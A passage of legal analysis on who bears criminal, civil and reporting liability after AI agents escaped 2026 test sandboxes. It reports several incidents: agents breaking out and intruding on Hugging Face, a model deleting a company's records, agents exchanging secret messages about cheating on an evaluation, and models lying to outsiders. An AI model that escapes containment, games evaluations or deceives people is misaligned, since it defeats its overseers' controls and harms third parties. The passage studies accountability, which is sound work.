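Under this theory, prosecutors must still prove that the accused intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, because recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. A developer that removes a model's filters for what it believes is a sealed exercise may be careless about whether the model gets out, but that does not mean the developer intended it to enter someone else's computer. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger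 and leaves its cage unlocked. His comparison describes negligence well, but negligence does not prove intentional access.

Prosecutors would also have to prove damage, and copying data generally does not count. They would have a better argument in the incident where Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records.

One of the two precedents Cohen and colleagues cite is *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let owners proceed with a claim that Porsche had intentionally accessed their cars with a remote software update that caused unintended damage. Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars, so the case is of little help in judging a developer whose model picks its own target.

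*United States v. Morris* is a closer precedent for the 2026 break-ins. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was and tried to keep the worm from overloading machines. He designed it to check each computer for an existing copy and, if it found one, to install another only one time in seven. Morris underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centers, and dealing with the worm cost each installation between $200 and more than $53,000. A court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

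On appeal, Morris argued that he had not intended to cause any loss. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors only had to prove he intended the access. Under that ruling, an experimenter's good purpose and failed precautions are no defense to the damage. The ruling also undermines any argument that a person must select each target, because Morris never picked most of the computers his worm entered.

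But Morris designed the worm to break into computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. He therefore intended unauthorized access, even though he let the program choose the computers. The developers of 2026 tried, however badly, to confine their models. *Morris* would support a charge against someone who releases a hacking agent on the internet and lets it find its own victims, but it does not support treating a developer's failure to confine a model as an intention to break in.

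### Earlier warnings

What a developer knew before the break-in could change this analysis. US courts let prosecutors prove knowledge through "willful blindness", meaning that the accused believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Another law firm's analysis, Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), adds that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could be evidence against the company that runs an agent.

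Early accounts said that OpenAI's models escaped on July 9, two days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. A later lawsuit, which draws heavily on technical reports from OpenAI and METR, alleges an earlier escape. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint says agents had reached the internet by May 26 through a flaw in an internal tool for fetching software, and that they took administrator control of the tool on June 26. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later.

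If OpenAI understood all this at the time, it would have trouble arguing that another escape was unforeseeable. That would not prove it knew its agents would break into another company. Willful blindness substitutes for knowledge, not intent, and the access offense requires intent. A prosecution would be less far-fetched on these facts than on OpenAI's first account, but still difficult.

The authorities have shown little interest in bringing a criminal case over the escaped tests, and no public sign of charges had emerged by early December 2026. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law.

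### Britain and government testers

British law has a similar gap. The basic offense in the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to secure unauthorized access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that this does not seem to fit OpenAI's conduct, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious harm online should be an offense. The act's offense of recklessly impairing a computer does not fill the gap, because the accused must know that their actions are unauthorized. Like section 1030(a)(5)(B), it covers intruders who are careless about the damage they cause, but not developers who carelessly let an AI system break in.

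The AISI incident is more complicated because the tester was part of a government, but working for the state does not authorize anyone to use a stranger's computer. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, is neither kind of agency, so its staff could not count on that exemption.

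Suing a government is harder than suing a company. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States over its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. A court would have to decide whether allowing a model onto the internet was such a decision or just poor engineering. In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' wrongs much as a private employer would be.

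Sinan Can Demir, the student in Texas who caught AISI's agent, would face another obstacle if he sued in an American court. Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits there. The exception for wrongful acts covers injuries and property damage but excludes claims based on deceit. Demir lost time and was lied to, so he would probably have no claim.

### Negligence, loss and the testing contractor

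The CFAA lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the act, so they face the same problem with intent as prosecutors do. Negligence is a more natural claim. The victim must show that the tester owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates.

A duty is easiest to establish when the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January 2026, before any developer had disclosed such a break-in. AISI's agents began contacting outsiders on July 25, four days after OpenAI publicly described the Hugging Face intrusion. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organization in OpenAI's position to find it harder to plead ignorance. AISI is therefore in a weaker position than Anthropic on foreseeability, although its agents did less damage.

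Harm can be foreseeable to a developer because of public disclosures or because of what its own logs show. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it did. The alleged events of May and June matter so much to claims against OpenAI because a developer can learn of such risks from its own logs.

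Proving a recoverable loss may be the biggest obstacle to a negligence claim. US courts often refuse to award damages in these cases for financial harm when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face spent money investigating, and the company whose records were deleted may have had to restore them. A company that never noticed the intrusion would have little to claim.

Responsibility would be harder to divide where a contractor helped run the test, as Irregular did for Anthropic. A company is liable for its own negligence but usually not for that of an independent contractor it hires. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test with internet access, so an outsider could sue both, and a court could assign each a share of the fault. A contract might require one company to reimburse the other, but it could not remove the outsider's claim against either.

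Product liability is a poorer fit because it usually applies to companies that sell or distribute a defective product, and some of the models involved were unreleased. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would class AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). That would help settle whether software is a product, but when an unreleased model escapes a test, the victim is still a bystander and the model still hasn't been sold.

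### The first lawsuit and California's autonomy law

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead asked for complete records of the models' activity and $100 million worth of computing power for defensive research, Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California state court. It appears to be the first suit against OpenAI over the incident, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The phrase about causing access fits an escaped agent better than the CFAA's wording.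 LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January. It stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. But removing that defense does not prove the rest of a claim, and OpenAI could still deny that it knew what its agents would do. Alston & Bird notes that the law leaves federal criminal liability unchanged.

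The weakest part of LASST's case may be its claim that it was injured. AB 316 applies where AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and nobody hacked LASST. The group says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance, but a judge might distinguish between responding to a threat and choosing to campaign about it.

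The suit seeks a court order rather than damages. Part of the proposed order would forbid OpenAI to *knowingly* access other people's computers or cause such access through its agents, so an accidental escape might not violate that part. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling or settlement had become public by early December.

State officials have stronger powers to get evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI. He said developers must ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Delaware's Department of Justice has also served OpenAI with a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Florida, which was already suing OpenAI,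 asked a court in September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. A subpoena is only a demand for information, and none of these actions means that OpenAI broke the law.

### Which incidents developers had to report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Only California's law was clearly in effect in July, since New York's requirements begin in 2027. A developer in California must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering such an incident, but does not have to tell the public.

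Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth does not, and applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations may not apply to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive the company. KQED reported that the law did not cover the incident, partly because of this exclusion, but Arnold and Llerena's more cautious reading is better.

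In July, little was public and it was unclear whether the models had deceived anyone. The evidence is now stronger, because an independent review found that several hundred agents had exchanged over 70,000 secret messages about cheating on the evaluation. The last condition, which concerns catastrophe, is harder to meet because the intrusion injured nobody. Reasonable lawyers could still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it.

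The fourth category fits the other incidents less well because it covers deception of the developer, and Mythos 5's false accounts deceived a software maintainer and a student. AISI had no duty under these laws anyway, because it was a tester and not a developer.

OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Data-breach laws mostly require the hacked company to notify people, which does little to help if that company has not noticed the breach. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the models it covers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but a brief intrusion may not do enough harm to count as serious.

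In October a White House working group declared that reporting and fixing such incidents was a mandatory national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the announcement did not explain how the government would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report. Anthropic has told the State Department about a case in which a test model submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and another in May. Nobody processed them. A law based on deaths and injuries would not cover early warnings like this.

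Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring reports of unexpected behavior, dangerous abilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. They would let agencies adjust the rules and demand details, since existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Routine incidents could go into periodic, confidential reports so that staff could deal with emergencies first.

### Proposals to make developers pay

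Trump's June order on hacking cases targets anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". That wording best fits a criminal who uses an agent as a tool. The order also could not remove the CFAA's requirement of intent.

Some of the president's allies want to go further. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed exempting AI developers from liability. According to Uren, Bessent believes the best way to guarantee safety is to make developers "liable for what they build and generate".

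Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers who failed to use reasonable safeguards would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

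This would largely close the gap in Ballard Spahr's theory, because prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone intended to enter the victim's computer. It would also make "reasonable safeguards" the central dispute in any case about testing. A developer running a hacking test always knows that the model may be able to hack, and often removes its filters on purpose. The law would need to make clear that a properly sealed network can be a reasonable safeguard, or it could penalize the test itself.

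The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December survey of AI bills. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that courts could already hold developers liable under ordinary tort law, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wanted this standard for serious physical injuries and deaths. That standard would not have applied to the 2026 break-ins.

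### Whether liability makes testing safer

Hawley predicted at the same hearing that developers facing liability would give "a little bit more attention" to how they train their models, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His reasoning applies well to testing, because the developer gains from a realistic test while outsiders suffer much of the harm if it escapes. Some of the missing precautions, such as looking up an invented company's name, would also have taken little effort.

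RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion column, argues that heavy penalties would slow American developers in their race with China. It compares such penalties to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison has some merit when a criminal misuses a released model. It does not fit a test that escapes containment, because the developer is running the test and no outside criminal is involved.

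A more serious worry is that liability would discourage developers from looking for incidents and disclosing them. LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's own technical report and blog post. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its records, and a company that expected a lawsuit for each discovery might not have searched. Arnold and Llerena point out a similar problem with reporting rules. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no law specifies how thorough those assessments must be, the company has a reason to do fewer or worse ones.

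That is a good reason to require minimum standards of testing and record-keeping alongside liability, but a weak reason to exempt developers. Under a reasonable-care standard, records can also protect a careful company. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record a test's risks, its containment and who approved it, because this can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Strict liability would give developers less reason to keep such records, since proof of care would not be a defense.

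Legislators could also reduce damages for developers that promptly notify the people affected and increase them for those that conceal an incident. Without such a rule, a victim who doesn't detect an intrusion may never know whom to sue, and a developer that searches its logs takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by not searching.
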